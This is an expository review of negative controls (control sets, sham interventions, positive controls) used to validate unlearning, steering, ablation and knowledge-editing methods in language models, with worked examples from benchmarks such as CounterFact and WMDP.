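# Negative Controls in Validating Targeted Interventions on Neural Networks

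## What a negative control is, and what targeted interventions do

A targeted intervention on a neural network is a change to its weights or internal activity that is meant to alter one behaviour, skill or piece of knowledge and leave the rest alone. Researchers use these interventions to delete private or dangerous information, correct outdated facts, make a chatbot refuse fewer harmless requests, and find out which parts of a network do what. A negative control tests whether the intervention leaves the rest alone. Researchers either measure the network on inputs where the intervention should change nothing, or replace the intervention with a dummy that should have no specific effect.

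A negative control is needed because a change in the target behaviour doesn't show that an intervention was precise. Breaking the whole model would also change that behaviour. In an extreme example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, that could answer questions about a set of people, and applied a common unlearning method to a tenth of that material. When asked what one man's parents did for a living, the original model replied that his father was a mechanic and his mother a florist. The altered model repeated the word "always". All three of the benchmark's forgetting scores, on which lower is better, were 0.00. The scores correctly show that the model stopped giving the answer, but they can't distinguish losing one fact from losing the ability to write English.

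### Four kinds of intervention

A neural network processes an input, such as a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer computes lists of numbers called activations, and the last layer produces an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms what it receives. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to reduce the loss, a measure of how far off the outputs are. An intervention can change the weights permanently, or change the activations only while it is applied.

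Unlearning aims to remove something from a trained model. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) proposes restricting the word to its strict sense, in which someone names a subset of the training data, the forget set, and the result should be indistinguishable from a model retrained from scratch without it. Most methods for language models use a shortcut instead. Gradient ascent, the method behind the "always" example, reverses training by adjusting the weights to make the text in the forget set less likely. This does not protect the rest of the model, so later methods add a term that does. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the general recipe, which in simpler symbols is to minimise *aF* + *bR*, where *F* falls as the model loses the target material, *R* is the ordinary loss on data the model should keep, and *a* and *b* set how much each counts.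 Some methods also penalise large changes to the weights.

Activation steering changes a network's activations without changing its weights. A researcher collects two groups of examples that differ in one respect, say prompts with a refusal and the same prompts with a helpful answer, averages the activations of each group at some layer, and subtracts one average from the other to get a steering vector, which is a direction in the space of activations. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) describes steering as replacing the activation *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the vector and *α* the strength. The later layers then process the shifted activation. Steering is popular partly because it usually needs less data than further training does, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. According to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*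 (2026), the effect of a fixed vector varies between inputs because it depends on the activation the vector is added to and on what the later layers do with the sum. Steering can therefore have quite different consequences on inputs the researcher didn't consider.

Ablation removes a component, such as a single neuron or an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text). *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) states the usual reasoning that if ablating a neuron significantly harms performance on a task, the neuron is causally important for that task. Later layers still need a number in the component's place, so removing it means replacing its value, commonly with zero, its average, or its value on another randomly chosen input.

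None of these replacement values is neutral. A university lecture, CS 221M's *interventions*, illustrates this with a tiny network that outputs the larger of two numbers. With inputs 3 and 5, one unit holds their difference, 2, and the network uses it to stop the smaller number from reaching the output. If that unit is set to zero, the 3 gets through as well, the last layer adds it to the 5, and the answer is 8. A zero in that unit means that the second number isn't the larger one, so zeroing the unit gives the rest of the network false information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information that ablation is meant to measure. They searched for the constant replacement value that did the least harm. On a task of completing sentences with the right name, the best constant did only 11.1% as much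 harm as zeroing for the median component of the small language model GPT-2. The excess, nearly 89% of the harm from zeroing, was all spoofing.

Editing changes one association or one mechanism. The standard example is an edit that makes a model complete "the Eiffel Tower is in" with Seattle instead of Paris. Some editors compute a small change to the weights. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, an editor that keeps the correction in a separate memory and uses it only when a classifier judges a new question relevant. An edit's scope is the set of inputs whose right answers it changes, including rephrasings and logical consequences of the original question. Predictions outside the scope should not change, and *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) defines locality as the rate at which they stay the same. Circuit editing applies the idea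 to a mechanism. For example, *Circuit Breaking* (2023) removes a behaviour by cutting selected connections between a network's components.

### Two forms of negative control

Experimental biologists have long repeated experiments without the key ingredient, or measured an outcome that the treatment can't affect. If an effect turns up anyway, something other than the treatment produced it. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology in 2010, and *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates their definition. A negative-control outcome is one that the exposure under study doesn't cause, and a negative-control exposure is one that doesn't cause the outcome under study. Either must share the biases that could distort the main result. Suppose that people who get a flu vaccine die less often in winter. If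 they also break fewer bones, which no flu vaccine prevents, they were probably healthier or more careful to begin with, and that may explain some of the vaccine's apparent benefit.

Both versions carry over to neural networks. A control set corresponds to the broken bones. The researcher applies the real intervention and measures its effect on inputs that it shouldn't affect. This detects collateral damage, meaning harm beyond the target. A sham intervention corresponds to a fake exposure. The researcher disturbs the network in the same way and by the same amount, but at a random or irrelevant place, and measures the target. This detects false credit, where the target score fell because of the size of the disturbance and would have fallen wherever it was applied. The two controls can disagree. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), the selected heads mattered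 far more than random ones, but the evidence that they were specific to the task was weak.

The requirement of shared bias is easy to neglect. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias. For a control set, the requirement is roughly that it covers what the intervention would be likely to damage. A near control set resembles the target in subject, wording or mechanism, while a far one, such as a general-knowledge benchmark, is unrelated to it. For example, after editing a model's answer about the class of the warship USS Lawrence, Mitchell and colleagues check its answer about the class of the USS Sumner. The easier version of their benchmark draws its out-of-scope questions at random, including one about which continent Mount Whillans is on, and only a very imprecise editor would change the answer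 to that.

Negative controls can be close to an edit in different ways. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) found that SERAC preserved the model's behaviour on 89.3% of questions about neighbouring subjects, but on only 33.1% of questions about the edited subject that were unrelated to the edit. This was probably because SERAC's classifier had come to rely on the subject's name. An evaluation that used only neighbouring subjects would have missed this failure.

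A control set can also be too narrow. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated a chip from early home computers and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, and removing any of 1,565 stopped none. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but they were not specific to that game. They make up adders and other general-purpose parts, and the other two games, which serve as the controls, test only a small part of what a processor does.

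A sham intervention shares the real intervention's biases when it matches it in everything except its target. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) uses such shams to test emotional steering in a model that handles images and text. When the real intervention scales selected neurons, one sham scales the same number of random neurons, and a stricter one also matches the number in each layer. When the real intervention adds a vector, the sham adds a random vector of equal length. The paper uses twenty independent draws of each kind of sham, because a single draw might give an unusual result by chance.

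Even a random direction may be too easy to beat. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) searched Llama-3.2-3B for a direction that carried information about a cue and influenced the model's explanation of its own answers. The direction clearly beat a random one, but a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels, which should have carried no information about the cue, reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. The effect was tiny to begin with, so this did not overturn a strong finding, but the random direction alone would not have revealed the problem. Real steering vectors can pass the harder test. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), the scrambled-label directions did almost nothing, while the real vectors kept a substantial effect.

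Sham interventions are less obvious for unlearning. One candidate is to run the unlearning procedure on material the model never learned. *Confess What You Know* (2026) did this to study badly chosen forget sets, not as a control, and found that it erased almost nothing and severely damaged the model's general abilities. The procedure itself can evidently cause some of the harm from unlearning, whatever its target.

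### An invented example

Suppose that an edit aims to remove a model's knowledge of chess openings, and that accuracy on questions about openings falls from 80% to 25%. Each question has four options, so a model that had lost only this knowledge and was guessing would score about 25%, but so would a model that the edit had ruined. The table shows two possible sets of control results for this drop. All the figures are invented.

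| Four-option questions | Before | After, case A | After, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: chess openings | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| Near control: chess endgames | 78% | 77% | 41% |
| Far control: geography | 82% | 82% | 79% |
| Target, with a sham edit instead | 80% | 78% | 38% |

The results in case A support the claim that the edit is precise. Endgames and geography barely change, and a sham edit of the same size lowers the target score by 2 points, compared with 55 for the real edit. In case B, the edit lowers the endgame score by 37 points, so it has removed a good deal of other chess knowledge along with the openings. The sham edit lowers the target score by 42 points, about three quarters of the real edit's effect. Geography drops by only 3 points in case B, so someone who ran only a general benchmark would probably have called this edit precise too.

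In its own experiments, *Prune to Probe* (2026) temporarily switches off selected neurons and rejects any case where random interventions also move the outcome substantially, however much larger the targeted intervention's effect is. This rule is stricter than subtracting the random effect, which would credit the edit in case B with the remaining 13 points. The stricter rule seems right for a claim about mechanism, since it is hard to identify a specific mechanism in a network that is fragile to any disturbance.

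Results can also be mixed, and what they mean depends on why someone made the edit. If performance on the near control falls but the sham has little effect, the edited location matters for openings and for other things too. If the near control holds but the sham also destroys performance on the target, knowledge of openings is fragile. That may satisfy an engineer who only wants the knowledge gone, but a researcher who wants to say where it is stored has learned very little.

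A real experiment comes close to case A. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, dropped by 40.6%, and a measure of general ability dropped by 1.0%. Ablating five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by about 6%, but the drop varied widely between draws.

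### When a control can fail, and where the target ends

Case A would mean much less if the model had scored 27% on endgames before the edit. That score is about what guessing would produce, so it could barely fall even if the edit destroyed all of the model's endgame knowledge. Drug trials can have the same problem. According to the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), a finding that a new drug is no worse than an old one is evidence that the new drug works only if the trial could have distinguished an effective treatment from an ineffective one, a property called assay sensitivity. A control set needs assay sensitivity too, because the hoped-for result is "no change".

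A null result on a negative control can mislead even without a floor effect. Bots and colleagues warn that it may reflect an imprecise estimate, which in this setting often means too few questions, or two biases that cancel out. For example, an edit could make a model worse at some endgame questions and better at others, leaving the average unchanged. The locality measure would detect this because it counts changed answers instead of comparing averages.

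The direct remedy is a positive control, which means deliberately damaging the model in a way that should lower its score on the control set and checking that the score falls. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ran positive controls alongside its ablation tests to find out how sensitive those tests were. Without this check, a failure to find an effect is hard to interpret.

All of this depends on what counts as the target, which is partly a choice. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope of an edit "may be unknown or ambiguous", and Yoon and colleagues give examples. Forgetting how to make bombs could mean losing only the step-by-step instructions, or a lot of ordinary chemistry as well. "Forget Stephen King" could cover his biography, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. The mathematics experiment has a milder version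 of this problem. Ablating the five heads cut performance on GSM8K by 40.6% and on plain arithmetic by 60.2%. The drop in arithmetic is a bad failure on a near control set if the target is word problems, but a success if the target is mathematical ability, because arithmetic then belongs in the target set.

In strict unlearning, researchers don't have to choose what counts as the target, at least in principle. The unlearned model should have only the abilities that a model retrained without the forget set would have. But as Xu and colleagues note, researchers often can't identify the training records behind a fact or capability they are asked to remove, so they have no retrained model to compare against. They then have to judge where the target ends, and they should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise they can count any damage close to the target as part of it, and no near control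 set will ever show harm.

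## Editing one fact: neighbouring facts as the control set

In the early 2020s, a common control for a fact edit was a question about some other fact, picked at random. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found that this control detected almost no damage. They compared their editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), with others on zsRE, a question-answering benchmark. Each of the 10,000 records held a fact to insert, a paraphrase of it and one unrelated fact. Before any editing, the language model GPT-2 XL got 24.2% of the unrelated facts right. After editing, it scored between 23.2% and 24.9% with all seven methods they tried. Either every method was extremely precise, or the edits damaged facts that the questions didn't test.

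ROME's own arithmetic suggests where to look. It changes one weight matrix *W* in a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each position in the text separately. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a lookup table. A subject's name, such as "Eiffel Tower", produces a list of numbers called a key, and the matrix turns the key into another list, the value, which carries what the model has learned about the subject. To move the tower to Seattle, ROME finds a value *v* that makes the model answer "Seattle". It then changes *W* so that the tower's key *k*₀ produces *v*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible overall. It follows from their formula that the value for any other key *k* moves by

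(*v* − *Wk*₀) × (*k*₀ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*₀ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₀),

where *C* describes how keys vary together across a large sample of Wikipedia text. The first factor is the whole shift from Paris to Seattle. The fraction is the share of that shift which the other key receives: 1 for the Eiffel Tower itself, and 0 for a key that doesn't overlap with it. A randomly chosen subject should usually get a share close to zero. The Louvre might get more.

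Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records, each specifying a false fact to insert into the model. The facts are false so that the model gives them a low probability before the edit, which makes it clear that any success is due to the edit. One record changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Two paraphrases test whether the edit generalises to other wordings. Ten neighbourhood prompts serve as the near control set. They concern other subjects that share the original answer, found by querying the Wikidata database. In this example, the subjects are native French speakers such as Montesquieu and Léon Blum, and the model should still give French as their mother tongue after the edit.

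The Neighborhood Score is the fraction of these prompts for which *P*\*(*o*ᶜ) > *P*\*(*o*\*), where *P*\* is the edited model's probability, *o*ᶜ the original answer and *o*\* the inserted one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the edited model completes "The native language of Montesquieu is" with "French" 30% of the time and "English" 10%, so the prompt passes. The same prompt for Léon Blum would fail if "French" got 15% and "English" 20%. If eight of ten prompts pass, the record scores 0.8. The score doesn't measure how far the probabilities moved, so the Montesquieu prompt would pass even if the probability of "French" had been 90% before the edit. The Neighborhood Magnitude, which averages *P*\*(*o*ᶜ) − *P*\*(*o*\*), would reflect that drop.

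Editors' scores differed widely on this control set. Plain fine-tuning, which trains one layer further on the new fact, lowered GPT-2 XL's score on zsRE's unrelated facts by only one point, but on CounterFact it cut the Neighborhood Score from 78.1% to 40.4%. The benchmarks' different edits and scoring rules may explain some of this contrast, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. On the larger GPT-J, fine-tuning always made the inserted answer likelier than the original (100% efficacy), but its Neighborhood Score was 10.3%, against 83.0% for the unedited model. ROME looked nearly harmless on the same model, with a Neighborhood Score of 78.9% and 99.9% efficacy.

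When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, two of the editing methods they compared with ROME also caused the model to generate text describing the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist. After the ROME edit, the model still placed Millikan in astronomy, as it had wrongly done before. This counts as a success for ROME because the edit didn't cause the error.

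Neighbouring facts can't reveal damage to the edited subject itself, though. After ROME made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift and concede that it is hard to measure. The same limitation hid SERAC's errors on unrelated questions about an edited subject.

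### Mentioning the edited fact

A year later, in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) found damage that the neighbourhood prompts had missed. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When earlier text mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They also found that words related to Rome, such as "Vatican", became more likely. They call such edits "loud facts".

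The lookup-table picture offers a plausible reason. Wherever "Louvre" appears in a text, its key receives the full shift towards Rome, regardless of what follows. Attention heads in later layers then carry information from that position to the end of the text, which is how ROME changes the model's answer about where the Louvre is. The edit doesn't restrict this signal to questions about location. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts don't mention the edited subject, so they never trigger the shift.

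Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built CounterFact+, which puts the edit sentence in front of each neighbourhood prompt. For example, the question about Montesquieu's native language now follows a statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is English. The right answer for Montesquieu is still French. They made one edit at a time, using ROME, its successor MEMIT (which spreads the change over several layers), or constrained fine-tuning (which limits how far any weight can move). The table gives the Neighborhood Scores for GPT-J and how far each edited model scores below the unedited one on the same prompts.

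| GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Shortfall, CounterFact | Shortfall, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | – | – |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The unedited model also scores 0.20 lower on the new test, which no edit can explain. The word "English" has just appeared in the prompt, and language models tend to favour answers that appeared recently (recency bias). Someone who compared only ROME's two scores would attribute the whole 0.46 drop to the edit, when the new prompts alone might account for 0.20 of it. Comparing ROME with the unedited model on the same prompts avoids this mistake. ROME's shortfall still grows from 0.04 on the old test to 0.30 on the new one, so most of the newly visible damage is real.

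The correction isn't perfect, because the edit sentence contradicts what the unedited model has learned but agrees with what the edited model has learned. The effects of the prompt and the edit may therefore reinforce each other instead of simply adding up. A prefix that named Darrieux without the word "English" would separate the two effects and be closer to the Louvre example.

The new test changed which editor looked best. MEMIT led on CounterFact and constrained fine-tuning tied for last, but constrained fine-tuning came first by a wide margin on CounterFact+. The reversal was starker on GPT-2 XL, where ROME beat constrained fine-tuning by 0.76 to 0.71 on CounterFact and lost by 0.14 to 0.38 on CounterFact+. This doesn't make constrained fine-tuning the better editor, because in Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J its edits carried over to only 47.9% of paraphrases, against 99.1% for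 ROME. An edit that often fails to reach rewordings of its own target probably also has less effect on other facts.

The Neighborhood Score also compares only two answers, so it would miss the rise of "Vatican". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added a measure that covers every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the neighbourhood KL divergence:

NKL = Σ *P*(*w*) log [*P*(*w*) / *P*\*(*w*)],

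where the sum runs over all tokens *w* in the model's vocabulary, *P* is the unedited model's probability and *P*\* the edited model's. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and they average it over all the neighbourhood prompts. Since both models read the same prompt, this measure has the right reference model built in, and nobody needs to subtract the effect of the added sentence afterwards. It confirms the new ranking on GPT-J. From CounterFact to CounterFact+, the divergence grew about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for constrained fine-tuning, which ended up with the lowest value.

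The absolute values need more caution. ROME's reported divergence on CounterFact+ is 0.000018, which would mean almost no change. Yet on the same prompts, the probability of the right answer minus that of the inserted answer averaged 0.11 in the unedited model and −0.12 after ROME's edits. A change of that size implies a divergence of at least 0.02. The calculation probably divided the sum by the number of tokens in the vocabulary, about 50,000. That would not affect comparisons between editors, but the small values are not evidence that the edits changed the model's output only slightly.

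### After thousands of edits

All of these tests examined a model after a single edit. Keeping a model up to date takes thousands of edits, usually made without restoring the original weights in between, so small amounts of damage can accumulate. Editing papers from 2025 and 2026 test for this damage and have changed their controls accordingly.

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) measures locality token by token against the unedited model's predictions. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) keeps only the CounterFact facts that the model got right before editing and counts how many survive. The unedited model scores 100 by construction under either rule, so the damage is easier to read than from a Neighborhood Score on which the unedited model scores 83.

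Both papers also measure general ability as an average over standard benchmarks, which is in effect a control set far from the edited fact. The table shows results, in per cent, from CounterFact edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The two papers use different benchmarks and scoring rules, so rows can be compared only within the same paper.

| Editor | Edits | Efficacy | Near control | General ability, before and after | Source |
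|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 97.3 | 31.0 | 63.4 → 62.2 | Park and colleagues |
| SUIT | 1,000 | 99.7 | 74.2 | 63.4 → 63.0 | Park and colleagues |
| UltraEdit | 3,000 | 35.9 | 6.4 | 62.1 → 60.8 | Jeong and colleagues |
| LocFT-BF | 3,000 | 99.8 | 1.9 | 62.1 → 41.9 | Jeong and colleagues |
| KLOD | 3,000 | 99.7 | 44.8 | 62.1 → 60.8 | Jeong and colleagues |

The model edited with AlphaEdit lost more than two thirds of the neighbouring facts, but its general ability fell by barely a point. As in case B of the chess example, a general benchmark alone would have missed most of the damage. General benchmarks do detect the worst damage, such as that from LocFT-BF, a fine-tuning method that trains on all the edits together in shuffled batches.

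AlphaEdit's result is surprising because its designers tried to prevent this by restricting each change to directions that leave the values for a large sample of existing keys alone. Park and colleagues attribute the problem to the keys. Part of a subject's key is much the same for many subjects, perhaps because it encodes a general property such as being a proper noun. An edit attached to that shared part will affect other subjects too, much as removing one task can damage others when their circuits overlap. On neighbourhood prompts, 81% of AlphaEdit's effect in the first edited layer came through the shared part. For SUIT, which removes most of the shared part before editing, the figure was 2%.

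Scores on neighbouring facts depend on the number of separate weight changes as well as the number of facts edited. The table's figures for AlphaEdit and SUIT come from edits in batches of 100. When Park and colleagues made the same 1,000 edits one at a time, AlphaEdit's score on neighbouring facts fell from 31.0% to 16.5%, and MEMIT's from 28.2% to zero. The result also depends on how much of the answer is checked. On zsRE, they tested whether the model's response still began the same way after editing. With AlphaEdit on GPT-J, the first token was unchanged in 94.4% of cases, but all of the first four tokens were unchanged in only 41.6%.

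Jeong and colleagues also measure changes in the whole output distribution, but over long runs of edits. After 3,000 edits, the average KL divergence at the answer positions of their locality prompts was 10.1 for LocFT-BF and 1.1 for KLOD. KLOD's training does not use the locality prompts, so this result is better evidence than low divergence on the edit prompts, which would prove little because the training penalises this kind of drift there.

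Weaker edits can't fully explain KLOD's higher locality. In the run shown in the table, its edits did carry over to fewer paraphrases than LocFT-BF's, 47.4% against 55.8%. But KLOD's edits can be made stronger by raising the probability the new answer must reach before editing stops. At the highest setting, they carried over to 62.4% of paraphrases, and locality was 19.5%, about ten times that of LocFT-BF. A locality of 19.5% is still poor, though, because it should be 100%.

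*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of the same problem. It tested GRACE, which keeps its corrections outside the model's weights, as SERAC does, and applies one when an input is close enough to a stored example. After 1,000 CounterFact edits on each of three models, GRACE had perfect efficacy and at least 99.8% locality, but it failed on at least 99% of paraphrases. It left the neighbouring facts unchanged because its edits hardly ever applied to anything except the original wording. A locality score therefore means little without the success rate on paraphrases. *SCAN* also tracked accuracy on six general benchmarks over 3,000 edits, and MEMIT's accuracy fell towards zero after 2,000.

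Readers also have to check how each paper defines its scores. Most editing papers use "specificity" and "locality" for roughly the same thing, but *MuEdit* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines specificity as how often the edited model gives the new answer, which is efficacy. Its editor's best specificity on zsRE is 0.88 and its locality is 0.63. A reader who took the 0.88 as specificity in the usual sense would badly overestimate how much the edits left unchanged.

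Researchers have largely stopped testing for loud facts in this work. The 2025 and 2026 locality scores quoted here all come from control questions with no edit sentence in front of them. An editor could score well on these and still make a model answer "Rome" whenever the Louvre has been mentioned. Ordinary text is also far more likely to mention an edited subject after 3,000 edits than after one.

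## Unlearning hazardous biology: testing benign knowledge near the target

Experiments on unlearning hazardous biology usually pair two multiple-choice tests. The target set is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2024. Its 1,273 biology questions are a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon, and its other questions cover chemistry and computer security. The control set is MMLU, a general knowledge test covering dozens of subjects. Researchers try to reduce the WMDP score to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, without lowering the MMLU score much.

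RMU, the unlearning method that Li, Pan and colleagues proposed alongside WMDP, does well on this pair. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) applied it ten times to Zephyr-7B, a small open language model. On average, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 63.7% to 28.6%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 56.5%.

Most of MMLU is a far control set, though, so an average over all its subjects can hide a large loss in a few of them. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, chose three subjects close to the WMDP targets: virology, college biology and computer security. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU cut accuracy on these subjects by 27.9% of its original value, compared with 48.4% on WMDP. The 27.9% figure understates the loss because guessing keeps accuracy above zero. Even methods that ruined the whole model lowered accuracy on the same subjects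 by only 57 to 59%. RMU therefore removed nearly half of the benign knowledge that these questions could measure.

### How representation misdirection works

RMU stands for representation misdirection for unlearning. It trains the model on two collections of text, a forget corpus about the hazardous subject and a retain corpus of ordinary text, often Wikipedia articles. In simplified form, it minimises

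‖*h*ᶠ − *βξ*‖² + *α*‖*h*ʳ − *h*⁰‖².

Here *h*ᶠ is the model's activation at a chosen layer while it processes the forget corpus, *ξ* is a random direction and *β* is a large number. The first term pushes these activations towards a long vector in that random direction, which the later layers can't use to produce a sensible answer. The second term keeps *h*ʳ, the activation on ordinary text, close to *h*⁰, the original model's activation on the same text, and *α* sets the weight of this term.

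The formula doesn't define the boundary between hazardous and harmless knowledge, so the model has to learn it from the two corpora. But Wikipedia articles differ from biology papers in subject, vocabulary and style, so training could satisfy both terms by disrupting everything that reads like a biology paper. This is more likely because the forget corpus contains a great deal of harmless text and comes from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, as Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*.

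### Accuracy loss at increasing distances

Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, replaced the choice between a near and a far control set with a scale. They start with the loss of accuracy on a single topic *c*,

Δ(*c*) = *U*(original model, *c*) − *U*(unlearned model, *c*),

where *U* is the share of questions about *c* that a model answers correctly. They then need a distance *d* between topics. The ripple effect at distance *x* from a target *t* is

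*R*(*x*) = the average of Δ(*c*) over all topics *c* with *d*(*t*, *c*) = *x*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that unlearning lowers accuracy on rhinoviruses from 80% to 70% and accuracy on another topic at the same distance from 80% to 76%. The ripple effect *R* at that distance is then the average drop, 7 points. An ideal method would presumably produce a large *R* near the target and an *R* close to zero far from it. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately leave open what *R* should be at the distances in between.

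The test was built largely automatically. A language model assigned each WMDP biology question a topic, and a search system ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles most similar to that topic. An article's rank served as its distance from the topic. Language models then extracted facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about it. The test covers 70,706 topics with 352,961 questions, at ranks from 1 to 1,000 in steps of five. For influenza B, the ten closest articles include those on influenza. Rhinoviruses appear between ranks 50 and 100, herd immunity between 250 and 500, and lists of films beyond 500.

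Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using models that other researchers had released publicly. The unmodified model's accuracy stayed high at every distance. All eight unlearned models were considerably less accurate at distance 1. This loss generally shrank with distance but was still visible beyond distance 50.

| Method | How it suppresses the target | Accuracy curve |
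|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Raises the loss on target text and lowers it on retained text | Falls by more than 25% at distance 1; large losses persist at all distances |
| TAR | Trains the model to resist attempts to restore the knowledge | Falls by more than 25% at distance 1; large losses persist at all distances |
| ELM | Imitates a model that doesn't know the subject | Recovers smoothly with distance |
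| RMU | Drags target activations towards a random vector | Falls at distance 1, then partly recovers |
| RMU+LAT | Adds attacks on the activations during RMU training | Moderate fall at distance 1 |
| RR | Sends target activations in unrelated directions | Moderate fall at distance 1 |
| PB&J | Alters activations by projection | Moderate fall at distance 1 |
| RepNoise | Makes target activations resemble random noise | Falls at distance 1, then partly recovers |

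These curves alone don't show that RR and RMU+LAT are the best methods, because the methods that caused more forgetting near the target also tended to lower accuracy more at distances 50 and 500. A gentler curve may therefore reflect a weaker intervention, as with the fact edits that spared neighbouring facts partly because they seldom carried over to paraphrases. The curves also depend on when training stops. Across eight training checkpoints, RMU's accuracy fell steadily, while ELM's fell at first and then partly recovered. A fair comparison would first match the methods on forgetting and then compare the rest of their curves.

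Accuracy was much higher at distance 1 than on the WMDP questions themselves. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the concepts behind them. A model can therefore lose harmless knowledge at distance 50 and still keep much of what the methods were meant to remove. But the RippleBench questions may be easier for reasons other than distance, because language models wrote them from encyclopedia articles, while specialists wrote WMDP.

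Rank is a convenient but rough measure of distance because it depends on how many articles Wikipedia has on a subject. The article at rank 400 from influenza may still be closely related to it, whereas the one at rank 50 from the Hadza people of Tanzania may already be off the subject. An average over many targets at rank 50 therefore mixes closely related articles with unrelated ones. Words with several meanings can also produce false neighbors. The articles nearest to the herbicide Agent Orange include a music album of the same name and the blood orange. For one question about aerosol science, the search returned a medieval Indian dynasty among the ten nearest articles, though Rinberg and colleagues found such oddities in fewer than 1% of the cases they reviewed.

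The curve may also overstate damage far from the target. WMDP has many targets, so the same article can be 500th on one target's list and third on another's, and Rinberg and colleagues count it at both distances. If unlearning damages that article's subject because of the close target, the loss also appears at distance 500 and looks like damage to a distant topic. They mention the alternative of counting each article only at its smallest distance, but chose the simpler average. Until someone recomputes the curves that way, the losses near the target are better evidence than the losses far from it.

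### Searching for knowledge holes

RippleBench only covers topics with a Wikipedia article near a target. Ko and colleagues instead went looking for harmless questions that an unlearned model could no longer answer, wherever those might be. They call such a question a knowledge hole if it meets four conditions:

1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
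4. Nobody could answer it from the information in the forget set.

The last condition is meant to separate unintended damage from the forgetting that the researchers wanted.

They made a near control set from keywords. For RMU, they took five keywords from each of 200 samples of the biology corpus and had a language model write a harmless question around each one. GPT-4o mini then discarded questions that were invalid or could be answered from the forget set, which left 105 of 1,000. For three other methods, the target was a set of 50 harmful samples on subjects such as drug abuse and weapons, and 161 of 200 questions remained. All the questions were open-ended, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers from 1 to 10. A score of 1 usually meant an incomplete answer or gibberish.

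Ko and colleagues also built a searched set by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. A copy of Llama 2 wrote questions, the unlearned model answered them, and GPT-4o mini set the reward. The reward was zero for an invalid question and the maximum of 10 for a valid question with a gibberish answer. Extra rewards for variety discouraged Llama 2 from repeating a successful question. They kept the questions that had earned a 10, then filtered them as before and removed near-duplicates.

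| Method | Target | Near set scoring 1 | Searched set scoring 1 | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | Harmful samples | 38.5% of 161 | 89.4% of 350 | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| GAKL | Harmful samples | 75.2% of 161 | 89.4% of 350 | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPOGD | Harmful samples | 31.7% of 161 | 82.3% of 300 | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | Hazardous biology | 45.7% of 105 | 98.7% of 75 | 58.5% → 57.4% |

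Ko and colleagues' introduction cites two of these figures together, 75.2% for near questions and 98.7% for searched ones, but they come from different methods, models and targets. The 75.2% is for GAKL, a form of gradient ascent, on a target unrelated to biology. RMU's failure rate on its near set was 45.7%.

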